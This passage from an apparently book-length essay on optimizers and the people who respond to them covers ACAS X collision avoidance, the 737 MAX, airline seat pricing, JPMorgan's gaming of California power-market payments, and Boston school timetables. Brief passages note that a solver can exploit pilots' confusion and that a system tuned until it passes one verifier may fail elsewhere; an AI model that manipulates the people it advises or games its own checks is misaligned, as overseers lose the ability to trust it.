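The solver first fills in the rows for one second. In the same layer, an advisory to the unreliable pilot has a cost of 0.01 plus half of the 0.5 chance of a collision if he ignores it, or 0.26. With two seconds left, silence is equally likely to lead to the same layer or a neighboring one. The solver uses the action with the lower cost in each case, so the cost of silence is 0.5 × 0.26 + 0.5 × 0.135, or about 0.198. The cost of an advisory is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.135 + 0.5 × 0.198, or about 0.176.

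For the reliable pilot, the best policy is to wait, since one advisory in the last second always works. For the unreliable pilot, the best policy is to alert at once, which gives him two chances to respond. If the solver assumes a reliable pilot but an unreliable one flies the aircraft, waiting leads to a collision 18.8 percent of the time, although the model predicted none. Alerting at once would reduce this to 15.6 percent.

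The choice between alerting and waiting also depends on the penalty assigned to an alert. If that penalty rises above about 0.031, waiting has the lower total penalty even for the unreliable pilot. People set the penalty for an alert, and computation cannot show that the value they chose is right.

The 2012 article shows a similar effect in a simplified version of ACAS X. Its model assumed that pilots need exactly five seconds to respond, so an alert less than five seconds before a collision had no benefit in the model, and the optimized system did not give one. A real pilot might have reacted faster and avoided the collision. The full model assigns probabilities to many different delays.

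### How analysts set the costs

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable Operational Performance* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes fifteen months of FAA-funded work at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to adjust the costs. In each of nine rounds, the computer produced a table from the current costs, and the analysts simulated it against TCAS. They listed where the table did worse, ranked the faults, and changed the costs that seemed responsible.

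They judged safety by the *risk ratio*, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Near collisions are too rare to estimate this ratio from recorded traffic, so they simulated millions of encounters using a statistical model built from nine months of US radar data. To assess nuisance alerts, they replayed more than 100,000 real encounters from 21 busy areas around airports. More than 80 percent of TCAS alerts in such data occur during normal operations, often when two aircraft pass each other with a planned vertical gap of 500 feet.

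Every round produced a table much safer than TCAS, but pilots would have found the early ones hard to accept. The first reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The table below lists the main faults and what the analysts did about them.

| Fault in early rounds | Change to the costs | Final round compared with TCAS |
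|---|---|---|
| More orders to climb or descend than TCAS | Higher cost for any alert, plus a cost that grows with the change in vertical speed the alert requires | 28% fewer disruptive alerts |
| Nearly five times as many reversals | Higher cost for a reversal, infinite cost for a second one | 65% or 68% fewer reversals |
| 54% more advisories to cross the intruder's altitude | Costs adjusted so that crossings occur only where the analysts found them acceptable | 53% fewer crossings |

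Holland and colleagues give both figures for reversals, and they report the reduction in all alerts as 59 percent in some places and 50 percent in another. ACAS X had a risk ratio of 1.48 percent, compared with 3.60 percent for TCAS, so it kept its safety advantage after the changes made for pilots. It did slightly worse on one measure, strengthening its advice 6 percent more often than TCAS, because it starts with the gentlest instruction that should work and strengthens it if necessary.

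An infinite cost is a hard constraint. The analysts added this one for much the same reason that Dantzig limited his bouillon cubes. The solver had produced ten reversals, which they had not thought to forbid. They could catch the fault in simulation because they knew what a pilot would think of it, and they examined hundreds of encounters individually to find similar faults.

Some faults came from the model used for the optimization. In the 2012 tests, ACAS X issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS to aircraft approaching parallel runways, an increase of more than a third. The model did not include such approaches, so the optimization could not account for them. To address this, Lincoln Laboratory developed a separate table for these operations, called ACAS Xo.

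### A pilot who may not respond

Radar records show that pilots vary widely in how quickly and how strongly they respond to advisories. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer model this variation by giving the pilot a 1/6 chance of responding at once when an advisory first appears, and the same chance each second after that until he responds. The average delay is five seconds, but about one pilot in fifteen has still not responded after fifteen chances. When the advisory changes, the chance is 1/4 each second and the average delay is three seconds.

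It is less clear what the pilot does between a change of advisory and his response to it, so there are two models. In the simpler one, a pilot who does not immediately follow the new advisory also stops following the old one. In the fuller one, he may continue to follow the old one. The equipment cannot directly observe whether the pilot has responded, so it estimates the probabilities from the aircraft's vertical speed, updates them every second by Bayes' rule, and uses them to choose the next advisory.

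They then compared tables optimized for these pilots with a table optimized for a pilot who always responds on a fixed schedule. They tested each one, along with TCAS, on half a million simulated encounters with each type of pilot. These are the near collisions per 100,000 encounters:

| Optimized for | Flown by fixed-schedule pilot | Flown by simpler random pilot | Flown by fuller random pilot |
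|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-schedule pilot | 5.8 | 14.0 | 9.3 |
| Simpler random pilot | 5.9 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| Fuller random pilot | 7.3 | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| TCAS, for comparison | 11.3 | 26.9 | 20.6 |

The table optimized for the fixed schedule did slightly better than the others when the pilot followed that schedule, but its rate of near collisions more than doubled with the simpler random pilot. The table optimized for that random pilot avoided most of this increase and did almost as well when the pilot followed the schedule. The difference between 5.8 and 5.9 is well within the error of the estimates. It issued alerts in about 12.9 percent of encounters, compared with 11.5 percent for the fixed-schedule table and 47.5 percent for TCAS.

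This is good evidence that a designer should not assume a perfectly predictable pilot. It is weaker evidence that these particular pilot models are realistic. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer chose 1/6 to produce an average delay of five seconds, and no person took part in the tests. The table designed for each random pilot also did well with the other, which gives some protection against choosing the wrong model. Neither model includes a reason for not complying, such as the air traffic controller's instructions at Überlingen. A pilot who ignores an advisory because someone he trusts has told him the opposite may keep ignoring it for longer than these random models predict.

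The table models the pilot only as someone who carries out advisories. Analysts working for the FAA set the penalty for an alert or a reversal. Pilots as a group influenced these penalties, since their complaints during the development of TCAS were the reason the analysts counted reversals and crossings. The solver has no variable for the analysts, so it cannot plan to influence them.

The solver can, however, make use of the pilot's weaknesses. If a pilot is descending toward an intruder and the system reverses its advice, the pilot in the simpler model will probably ignore both advisories, which Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer point out is much safer than continuing to descend. The solver therefore gains something from a reversal even if the pilot does not obey it. Nobody programmed it to use confusion this way; the benefit arises because the model describes how pilots become confused.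 The effect is harmless here, since the solver can choose only from a short list of standard advisories and the analysts penalize reversals. A solver with a richer model of people and freer choice of what to tell them would have more such opportunities.

### What the proofs covered

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, went beyond simulation and looked for situations in which the advice was provably safe. Their work, part of the FAA's program, resembles guaranteed-safe AI more closely than most of the engineering described so far. One program had optimized the table, and a separate proof gave a standard for checking it.

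Each advisory has a *safe region*, a set of positions and speeds from which following the advisory can never lead to a near collision. The derivation of these regions was checked with the theorem prover KeYmaera. The optimization assigned probabilities to the pilot's responses, but the model in this proof is nondeterministic. After an initial advisory, the pilot may wait up to five seconds and may meanwhile accelerate up or down at up to a third of gravity. The pilot must then accelerate in the advised direction with at least a quarter of gravity until reaching the required speed, and may always do more than the minimum. After a strengthened advisory, the pilot may wait only three seconds and must then accelerate with at least a third of gravity.

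The proof also assumes perfect sensors, an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed, no turns by either aircraft, and a pilot who obeys the advisories. The optimization can account for disobedience by assigning it a probability, but a proof that no collision will occur must exclude it, because no advisory can protect an aircraft whose pilot ignores it and flies into the intruder's path.

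Jeannin and colleagues then compared the safe regions with nearly all of the 648.6 billion points in the table. With a pilot delay of three seconds, the advice fell outside the safe region at 2.3 percent of the points, about 15 billion, even though a safer alternative existed. With no delay, the figure was 2.4 percent. The remaining points are not all proven safe, because they include some where no advisory could guarantee safety.

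One counterexample can be checked by hand. The intruder is 1,200 feet above the pilot's own aircraft and descending at 50 feet per second, while the pilot is climbing at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second, so they will meet in about 22 seconds. If nobody intervenes, they pass each other's altitude after 12 seconds and are about 1,000 feet apart vertically when they meet. But the table's advisory is "do not climb." A pilot who levels off at a quarter of gravity rises about another 155 feet. The intruder descends about 1,110 feet in the 22 seconds, so obeying the advisory causes a near collision, with the aircraft within 70 feet of each other vertically.

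The main cause was a poor estimate in the table of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving it. Many of the other counterexamples were less serious than they look, because the proof required an advisory to be safe if the pilot followed it forever, whereas ACAS X would often have corrected it a few seconds later. A percentage of table points also does not measure how often aircraft get into such situations. The check left out the adjustments ACAS X makes in flight, for example near the ground, and the values it interpolates between table points.

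Jeannin and colleagues were discussing three ways to use the safe regions in ACAS X. The developers could give unsafe advisories a prohibitive penalty during optimization, add such a penalty in flight, or place a safety filter after the table. *Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Dynamics* (2017) came from a group that had been the program's independent verification team since 2013.

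Later proofs allow the intruder to maneuver. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) treats the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. It proves that from certain starting positions the pilot of the equipped aircraft always has a maneuver that prevents a collision, provided that the intruder's ability to maneuver stays within set limits. Safety then depends more on the pilot, who has to make that maneuver, whereas the earlier proof covered every way of obeying an advisory. The older safe regions are still used to test proof methods, most recently in *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which transfers the safety proof from one mathematical description of a region to another.

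### Standards and recent evaluations

In 2015 Jeannin and colleagues expected ACAS X to enter service around 2020. Standards bodies published requirements for the airliner version, ACAS Xa, in October 2018 and for the unmanned aircraft version, ACAS Xu, in December 2020. They revised the ACAS Xa requirements in June 2023. Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, a Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre paper that cites work from 2024, still describes TCAS II version 7.1 as the system in current commercial use.

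The standard for ACAS Xa defines 362 algorithms over 489 pages, and manufacturers receive the optimized tables as separate files. According to Stroeve, the standard leaves out the decision process and the penalties from which the computer produced those tables. A manufacturer can therefore reproduce the advice exactly without knowing how many alerts the standard's developers considered as bad as one near collision, and anyone who wanted to dispute that judgment would have to find it elsewhere.

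Stroeve simulated pairs of aircraft on course for a near collision, varying the pilots' delays, the strength of their responses and whether they responded at all. The pilots' behavior usually affected the risk more than anything else, and far more than the choice between TCAS II and ACAS Xa. In one simulated encounter, a pilot who responded late caused a near collision that did not occur when he ignored the advice altogether. By the time he began to level off, the system in the other aircraft had changed its advice to allow for his inaction.

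ACAS Xa handled many encounters with turns or changes in vertical speed considerably better than TCAS II when the sensors were accurate and the pilots responded in the standard way. It was sometimes less robust to sensor errors. Earlier safety studies had simulated encounters with perfect altitude readings and added altitude errors to the results afterward. When Stroeve put the errors into the simulation, so that they could change the advice, the estimated risk in encounters with horizontal turns rose by 63 percent for ACAS Xa and by 5.6 percent for TCAS II. In encounters with changes in vertical speed, it rose by 20 percent for ACAS Xa and by 8 percent for TCAS II.

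Stroeve suggests that the analysts may have tuned ACAS Xa too closely to the simulations they used to judge it. He does not test this explanation, but it fits the way they worked. In each round, they favored whatever scored well in the same kind of simulation, so an error in the simulation could influence the costs without anyone noticing. He recommends that regulators test such systems with models the designers did not use. The same precaution would apply to a guaranteed-safe AI system whose developers revise it repeatedly until it passes a particular verifier.

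ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also keep aircraft safe while preventing them from finishing their flights. It guides remote pilots around other traffic well before a collision threatens. In one simulation, two drones flew at the same speed on paths that converged at 45 degrees. Each pilot turned away as the guidance directed, then steered back toward his course when it allowed. The drones kept forcing each other off course and never reached their destinations. Like the robot that leaned on the door, they met the safety requirement without completing the task, but here the result came from two systems interacting.

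### The Boeing 737 MAX

The designers of ACAS X modeled uncertainty about pilots and measured what happened when the model was wrong. Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX relied on a much simpler assumption about pilots. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could automatically push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor on each aircraft activated MCAS repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

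The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the assessment in a September 2019 report. Boeing had assumed that if the function activated by mistake, pilots would recognize the problem and promptly counteract it with the controls and procedures they already knew. It tested unintended activation in a simulator but did not simulate the sensor fault that could cause it. On the actual flights, that fault also set off other warnings, including one for an impending stall. The crews had to interpret them all while the nose kept dropping, and they did not respond as the assessment had assumed.

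The safety argument for MCAS used an assumption about the pilot to help justify the design, although the system itself had no model of the pilot and did not optimize anything. The case is therefore relevant to any guarantee that depends on people. The proofs for ACAS X explicitly assume that the pilot responds within five seconds, so a critic can ask whether a tired crew would do so with several alarms sounding. The Safety Board called for much the same scrutiny of aircraft like the 737 MAX, recommending that where a safety assessment relies on immediate and correct action by pilots, manufacturers consider how all the cockpit alerts would affect that action.

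## Airline seats and electricity markets, where people respond to the optimizer

The collision avoidance table includes the probability that a pilot will respond to its advice. Airline booking systems and electricity markets deal with far more people, but for a long time their optimizers did not model how those people would respond. They represented passengers as counts of tickets sold and power companies as lists of prices. Yet both groups reacted to what the optimizers did, with passengers buying whatever was cheapest and traders at one bank working out which bids would make the market software overpay them.

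### Littlewood's rule

Airlines sell seats in the same cabin at different fares. Leisure travelers tend to book early and look for low fares, while business travelers book late and pay more. An airline that sells too many cheap seats has to turn away late customers, and one that sells too few flies with empty seats.

In 1972 Ken Littlewood of British Overseas Airways Corporation published a rule for a flight with two fares. Suppose x seats are left and someone asks for one at the low fare, f₂. Selling it brings in f₂ for certain. Keeping it brings in the high fare, f₁, but only if at least x high-fare customers turn up later. The airline should therefore sell the cheap seat as long as

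f₂ ≥ f₁ · P(D ≥ x)

where D is the number of customers who will want the high fare. Once the number of seats left falls to the *protection level*, the airline stops selling the low fare and holds the rest for high-fare customers.

An airline might sell a 100-seat flight at fares of $400 and $200, with high-fare demand equally likely to be any whole number from 31 to 50. A 40th seat held for high-fare passengers will sell if demand is at least 40, which has a probability of 11 in 20. Holding that seat is therefore worth $220 on average, more than the $200 low fare. Holding a 41st seat is worth exactly $200, so the airline gains nothing by doing so. It protects 40 seats and sells up to 60 at the low fare. If the low fare were $300, it would protect only 35. In general, the airline sets the protection level so that high-fare demand is at or below it with probability 1 − f₂/f₁, where f₁ is the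 high fare and f₂ is the low fare. Here that level is the median of high-fare demand, because the low fare is half the high one.

The rule assumes that low-fare customers book first and that nobody who would pay the high fare will take the low one. Airlines tried to make the second assumption true by attaching conditions to cheap tickets, such as a minimum stay, early booking or no refunds. *On Policies for Single-leg Revenue Management with Limited Demand Information* (2018) explains that the drawbacks of *basic economy* fares are likewise meant to keep travelers who care little about price from choosing the cheaper ticket. *Optimization of mixed fare structures*, by Fiig, Isler and colleagues, says the assumption was never quite accurate but was tolerable. It cites an estimate that systems built on the assumption raised airlines' revenue by 4 to 6 percent.

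### The spiral down

Low-cost carriers then began selling tickets with few or no conditions, and older airlines simplified their own fares to compete. Customers who used to buy expensive tickets could now buy cheap ones. Recorded high-fare sales fell, so the forecasts of high-fare demand fell too. The optimizer then protected fewer seats, which left cheap seats available to more customers. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyzed this loop mathematically. Some practitioners already knew of it, and a simulation had demonstrated it in 2001.

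An invented example shows how the loop works. A flight has 100 seats, fares of $400 and $200, and 80 customers for every departure. Twenty of them will buy only the flexible $400 ticket. The other 60 buy the $200 ticket when it is available and the $400 ticket when it isn't. The two groups arrive evenly mixed. After each flight, the airline forecasts that high-fare demand will center on the number of $400 tickets it sold. Because the low fare is half the high one, Littlewood's rule makes that number the next protection level. The airline starts by protecting 84 seats.

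| Flight | Seats protected | Sold at $200 | Sold at $400 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 12 | 68 | $29,600 |
| 2 | 68 | 24 | 56 | $27,200 |
| 3 | 56 | 33 | 47 | $25,400 |
| 4 | 47 | 40 | 40 | $24,000 |
| 5 | 40 | 45 | 35 | $23,000 |
| Limit | 20 | 60 | 20 | $20,000 |

On the first flight, the airline offers the low fare to 16 customers. Of these, 12 take it and 4 buy the flexible ticket at the high fare. The other 64 customers are offered only the high fare and pay it. The airline records 68 high-fare sales, concludes that it protected 16 too many seats for high-fare customers, and offers the low fare to 32 customers on the next flight. It would have earned $32,000 on every flight if it had never offered the low fare.

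The sales records in this example are accurate because the aircraft is never full, so the airline turns nobody away and counts every customer. Forecasters often also have to deal with sold-out flights, where sales don't show the demand that could not be served, as *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (2026) points out. They have methods for estimating the missing customers, but those methods would not help here. The airline's mistake is to treat high-fare demand as a fixed fact about the market, when the number it measures depends on how many cheap seats it offered.

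Protection levels do not always fall. If the same flight had 120 customers in the same proportions and the airline protected 60 seats, it would sell 70 tickets at $400 and protect more seats next time, which would be an improvement. In the conference version of the paper, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) describe theorems that give conditions under which the levels converge, "in many cases downward." The theorems cover an airline that applies Littlewood's rule and estimates high-fare demand from past sales without accounting for how its own protection level affected those sales.

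In their numerical example, a flight has 100 seats and fares of 1 and 0.7. On average, 50 customers want only the low fare, 50 prefer it but would pay the high one, and 50 want only the high fare. They arrive in that order. The airline should protect 95 seats for the high fare. Its manager wrongly believes that there are just two groups of 75, one for each fare, and the rule then gives 70, which is a moderate mistake. But when the manager updates the protection level after each flight, starting from 100, it eventually falls to zero, the worst possible value. Expected revenue drops from about 96 to about 71, even though demand exceeds the number of seats. Once the airline has sold all the low-fare seats it allows, high-fare sales cannot exceed the number of seats protected, so the manager can infer from the records that the airline has protected too many seats but hardly ever that it has protected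 too few.

In the refinery example, feedback left the plant at the wrong optimum because it corrected the model's predictions but not its slope. In the airline example, feedback makes the decisions worse. This can also happen in a warehouse that runs out of stock, records low sales and orders less. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) shows stock levels deteriorating this way in a simulation, but calls the result unrealistic because any inventory manager would correct the forecast. That correction is easier when one person can see the empty shelf. But an airline analyst looking at this flight sees a forecast of high-fare sales that gets closer to the outcome each time.

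### Adding the customer's choice

One remedy is to model how customers choose among the fares they see. Talluri and van Ryzin (2001), in *Revenue Management Under a General Discrete Choice Model of Consumer Behavior*, replace the demand for each fare with the probability that a customer buys it given the other fares on offer. The airline then chooses which set of fares to offer.

In their example, an airline can offer a full fare of $800, a $500 fare that requires booking 21 days ahead, and a $450 fare that also requires a Saturday-night stay. Offering only the full fare brings in an average of $240 per arriving customer. Adding the $500 fare raises the average to only $280, because some business travelers can book 21 days ahead and switch to it. Adding the $450 fare instead raises the average to $465, because business travelers will not stay over Saturday and keep paying $800, while half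 of all customers are leisure travelers who buy the cheaper ticket.

The best offer also depends on how many seats remain. A seat sold now cannot be sold later, so the airline subtracts from each offer's expected revenue the probability of a sale times v, the expected value of a seat in later sales. The full fare alone sells a seat to 30 percent of customers and is worth 240 − 0.3v. The full fare with the $450 fare sells a seat to 80 percent and is worth 465 − 0.8v. These are equal at v = $450. When seats are scarce enough to be worth more than that, the airline should offer only the full fare. The full fare with the $500 fare is never the best of the three offers.

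Fiig and colleagues found a way to keep using the old optimizers. They adjust each input fare to reflect the revenue lost when customers buy down. Their example is a flight with 100 seats and six fares with no conditions attached.

| Lowest fare open | Total customers | Revenue if nobody buys down | Revenue if everyone buys the lowest fare | Adjusted fare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 | 31.2 | $37,486 | $37,486 | $1,200 |
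| $1,000 | 42.1 | $48,415 | $42,167 | $428 |
| $800 | 56.9 | $60,217 | $45,536 | $228 |
| $600 | 76.8 | $72,165 | $46,100 | $28 |
| $400 | 103.7 | $82,918 | $41,486 | −$172 |
| $200 | 140.0 | $90,175 | $28,000 | −$372 |

Opening the $1,000 fare brings in about 11 new customers, but the 31 who would have paid $1,200 now pay $200 less each. The net gain per new customer, called the adjusted fare, is $428. An optimizer that assumes nobody buys down would keep opening lower fares until the aircraft was full, at $400. If everyone then pays $400, the flight earns $40,000. With the adjusted fares, the same optimizer stops at $600, leaves 23 seats empty and earns $46,100.

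This works only if the airline knows how many customers would pay more. Its sales records don't show this directly, and they usually leave out people who looked and bought nothing. Talluri and van Ryzin developed a statistical method to estimate the arrival rate and the choice probabilities together from sales alone. The form of the choice model also matters. Cao, Kleywegt and Wang, in *Network Revenue Management under a Spiked Multinomial Logit Choice Model*, built a model around the finding that an outsized share of airline customers picks the cheapest fare available.

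Talluri and van Ryzin acknowledge that customers in their model choose only among the fares open at the moment of purchase. The model leaves out customers whose choice depends on the airline's policy, such as a traveler who has noticed that fares on a route drop in the last week and waits until then to buy. Such a traveler is responding to the optimizer, and modeling her would mean predicting how customers will react to a policy it has not yet chosen.

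### Dispatching power plants

In large parts of the United States, an independent system operator runs the grid and a wholesale electricity market. Once a day, it runs an optimization to decide which power plants will operate the next day and at what output. For a single hour, a simplified version is to

- minimize Σ(S·start + M·on + c·x) + K·z + Σ K_line·z_line
- subject to Σ(m·on + x) + z = D (supply meets demand)
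- 0 ≤ x ≤ X·on (each plant's range above its minimum output)
- |flow| ≤ F + z_line (each transmission line)

The first sum is the cost of the plants. Each plant is either on or off. It charges S to start, M to run at its minimum output m, and c for each megawatt-hour (MWh) x above that minimum, up to X. D is demand, and the flow on each line depends on where the plants and customers are. The shortfalls z let the solver break a constraint at a *penalty price*. K is the price of leaving one MWh of demand unserved, and K_line is the price of overloading a line by one megawatt. People choose these prices. If they set K below the cost of an expensive plant, the solver would leave customers without power rather than run it. The full problem covers 24 hours, limits how quickly a plant can change its output, and sets a minimum time it must run once started.

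The operator publishes the rules in a tariff, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve. But the companies that sell power submit the prices S, M and c, so people affected by the result provide part of the objective.

The market price at a location is the cost of supplying one more MWh there. At that price, a plant that the grid needs may not cover its costs. Suppose demand is 100 MW for an hour. Plant A can produce anything from 0 to 80 MW at $30 per MWh. Plant B charges $50 per MWh and cannot run below 40 MW. A cannot meet demand alone, so B has to run, and the cheapest combination is 60 MW from A and 40 MW from B, at a cost of $3,800. One more MWh would come from A, so the price is $30 per MWh, and B receives $1,200 for power it offered at $2,000.

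B would lose money by following instructions, so the operator gives it a *make-whole payment* of $800, which power buyers fund. The payment covers the difference between B's revenue and its bid, whatever its actual costs are. If B bid $90 per MWh instead of $50, it would still run at 40 MW because A would still be too small, and the price would still be $30, but the make-whole payment would rise to $2,400.

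### JPMorgan's bids

FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes how a subsidiary of JPMorgan Chase used such payments between 2010 and 2012. The bank had acquired the right to sell power from several old gas-fired plants in Southern California when it bought the failing Bear Stearns in 2008. The plants were inefficient, and their running costs usually exceeded the market price of power, which averaged $30 to $35 per MWh. To gain experience, the subsidiary rented two similar units at Huntington Beach in January 2010. For eight months, they lost money and rarely ran.

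The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) let a plant charge up to twice its estimated cost for running at minimum output. In September 2010, JPMorgan's traders began charging that maximum for the Huntington Beach units, about $90 per MWh for the first 91 MW. For power above that level, they bid the lowest price allowed, −$30 per MWh, offering to pay CAISO to take it. One unit could produce about 225 MW, so the average price of its full output was about $19 per MWh. Because that average was low, the solver scheduled the units for the next day.

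On the day itself, a second market let plants buy back power they had promised to deliver. The traders bid slightly above the expected price, so CAISO often cut the units back to their minimum output. The formula for make-whole payments contained a factor for how much of its scheduled power above the minimum a plant had actually produced. This factor was zero at minimum output, which canceled most of the reduction in the payment that the −$30 bids would otherwise have caused. The zero factor also let the plant collect its full $90 for the minimum output on top of the market revenue for the same power.

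According to FERC, one unit earned $71,962 in the market on September 22, 2010, and spent $106,567 on gas and other running costs, a loss of $34,605. CAISO then paid it $159,987 in make-whole payments, for a profit of $125,382 before rent. Over about six months, the two units lost $7.6 million at market prices and received $34.6 million in make-whole payments. An internal presentation called this a "new asset optimization strategy."

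FERC investigated twelve strategies in all. Several relied on the plants' physical limits, which the optimization had to take into account. In one, the traders bid −$30 for the last hours of a day so that the plants would be running at high output at midnight. They then bid $999 for the next two hours, midnight to 2 a.m., when market prices were around $12. The plants could not shut down instantly, so CAISO had to pay $999 for the power they produced while slowing down. CAISO's software handled each day's bids separately and had already scheduled the first day when it received the bids for the second.

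The traders tried something similar with a plant in Michigan. After winning a schedule for the last four hours of October 31, they raised the plant's stated minimum running time for the next day from 4 hours to 20 and most of its energy prices to $1,000. The market software would have accepted this and paid about $2.5 million for power that cost $123,000 in gas, but an employee of the Midwest operator, MISO, overrode the software by hand.

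Market monitors at both operators reported the bidding to FERC. The subsidiary settled in July 2013, agreeing to pay a $285 million civil penalty and return $125 million in alleged unjust profits, of which $124 million went to California ratepayers. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the law.

CAISO's *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013) called the $410 million total historic. Mark Toney of the Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, said in the Los Angeles Times' *JPMorgan settles energy market rigging case for $410 million* that it almost felt like the cost of doing business. The settlement left the bank $285 million worse off than if it had never tried the scheme, assuming that $125 million of the total covers everything it gained. But on those figures, a similar scheme would still be profitable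 on average if the chance of getting caught were below about 30 percent.

### Closing the gaps

CAISO and MISO changed their tariffs five times in 2011 and 2012 because of these bids. They asked for four of the changes to take effect on the day they were filed, so that traders could not keep bidding the same way while FERC considered the request. CAISO also corrected the flawed payment formula and recalculated past payments. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants CAISO's Request for Declaratory Order* (2013) put the amount power sellers would have to repay at $52 million.

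Fixing one rule at a time was not enough. According to FERC, the traders began ten of the twelve strategies after its investigation had started. They received daily reports of which plants the software had scheduled and at what prices, and by testing bids they learned to predict its response. They treated the optimizer as the system to be controlled, much as a refinery engineer moves a valve to measure a step response.

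FERC therefore relied on a broader rule, which prohibits fraud even when no specific tariff provision is violated. It said that no list of prohibited conduct could be complete. In an earlier case involving Enron, it had argued that a regulator that had to foresee every trick would "continually fight the last war." But a rule against fraud depends on intent. A person can judge intent from emails, spreadsheets and evasive answers to a market monitor, but the dispatch software receives none of these.

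Make-whole payments continue, and batteries have created new ways to game them. The payments were designed for gas plants, which are costly to start, and they suit batteries poorly. In August 2025, Energy-Storage.news' *CAISO monitoring for ‘detrimental market behaviour’ in BESS Bid Cost Recovery process* reported that CAISO's market monitor had identified concerns about gaming by battery owners. RTO Insider's *CAISO Department of Market Monitoring (DMM)* lists fines that FERC approved against Sonoran West Solar Holdings, which received payments it was not due by submitting misleading figures for its batteries' initial charge. It also notes a unanimous vote for new rules on these payments to storage.

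Make-whole payments of this kind are small relative to the whole market. According to the CAISO Department of Market Monitoring's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026), they totaled $137 million in CAISO's own area in 2025, about 1.6 percent of the $8.45 billion cost of supplying that area. Batteries there received 5 percent of the payments, down from 13 percent in 2024. The department considers the market competitive overall.

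CAISO's staff intervene much more often than fraud cases would suggest, and for ordinary reasons. In the early evening, when solar output fades, they manually raise the demand forecast, D in the equations above. The monitor found that for the hour ending at 7 p.m. in 2025, they added an average of about 1,400 MW in the market that runs every fifteen minutes, but only 430 MW in the one that runs every five. The difference helped push evening prices higher in the fifteen-minute market than in the five-minute one. These additions were smaller than in the two previous years. Like the limits that refinery operators tighten, they provide a safety margin, which power buyers pay for through higher prices.

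### Passengers and traders

A passenger who buys a $200 seat has no reason to think about how her purchase affects the protection level on next week's flight. The airline's loss is a side effect of many people shopping as usual, without coordinating. The electricity traders, however, studied a formula and submitted bids because of the money they would receive under it. In both cases the optimizer calculated correctly from numbers that did not mean what its designers assumed, but the two problems needed different remedies.

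The airlines' newer remedy is a choice model, which represents how passengers choose among the available tickets. This can work because passengers' preferences change slowly and do not depend much on which algorithm the airline uses. The older remedy was to attach conditions to cheap tickets so that customers would behave as the model already assumed. It worked until competitors stopped imposing the conditions.

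In the electricity markets, nearly all the remedies changed the rules. CAISO and MISO rewrote payment formulas, and FERC imposed penalties. The software does include one automatic check, which can lower sellers' bids before it sets prices when a congested line leaves few competitors. In 2025 the check changed 28 percent of the day-ahead bids subject to it. It is based on the seller's market position and bid and does not predict behavior. A statistical model of past bids would have been a poor defense against the traders, because by September 2010 the Huntington Beach units had submitted unremarkable bids for eight months.

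The nondeterministic models in the guaranteed-safe AI proposal seem better suited to the traders, because they do not require anyone to predict which bids a company will choose. Listing everything a person might do is usually hard, but a tariff limits what a seller can submit. In California, a bid for power above the minimum output had to be between −$30 and $750 per MWh, a ceiling later raised to $1,000. A verifier could in principle search the permitted bids for any that lead to a payment far above the plant's costs. Someone would first have to specify how large a payment is unacceptable. CAISO might have found that easier than forbidding the nine strategies used in its market, because it had not thought of them. The check would also have to cover both markets and every condition in which a plant could start the day. The $999 bids after midnight paid off only because the previous day's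 bids had left the plants running.

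## School timetables in Boston and lung allocation in the United States

A public body chooses the objective for school timetables in Boston and for lung allocation in the United States. The parents and patients affected have no input comparable to the bids that power companies in California could submit to the optimizer that scheduled their plants. In 2017 Boston's school district withdrew a computed timetable 16 days after its governing committee had approved it. In 2023 the network that allocates donated organs corrected a scoring formula under which patients with blood type O were getting fewer lungs.

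### Bus routes and start times

A school district needs fewer buses if each bus serves several schools in a morning, which works only if the schools start at different times. Suppose a high school and two elementary schools need ten buses each, and a bus can serve one school an hour. The district needs thirty buses if all three schools start at 8:30, but only ten if the high school starts at 7:30 and the elementary schools start at 8:30 and 9:30.

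If the district wants the teenagers to start at 8:30, it can swap the high school's start time with the first elementary school's and keep its ten buses, or let both start at 8:30 and pay for ten more. If a bus costs $100,000 a year and the elementary school has 400 families, the extra buses are worth buying only if sparing each family an earlier start is worth more than $2,500 a year. An objective with no term for family disruption implicitly sets that value at zero, so the solver will always return the swap.

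Boston's problem had the same structure, with about 125 schools. In the winter of 2016 the district launched a competition for a better way to design bus routes, and a team from MIT won. *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes*, by Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, describes the team's method. The routing program assigns students to stops and combines the stops into routes. It keeps several sets of routes for each school, because the set that suits one school best may leave its buses badly placed for the next. An integer program, an optimization with whole-number variables, then picks one set per school so that the schools can share buses efficiently.

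Start times are harder to choose because the cost of each school's time depends on the times of the others. In outline, the task is to

- minimize Σ C(i, s, j, t)·a(i, s)·a(j, t) + Σ w(i, s)·a(i, s)
- subject to exactly one start time for each school

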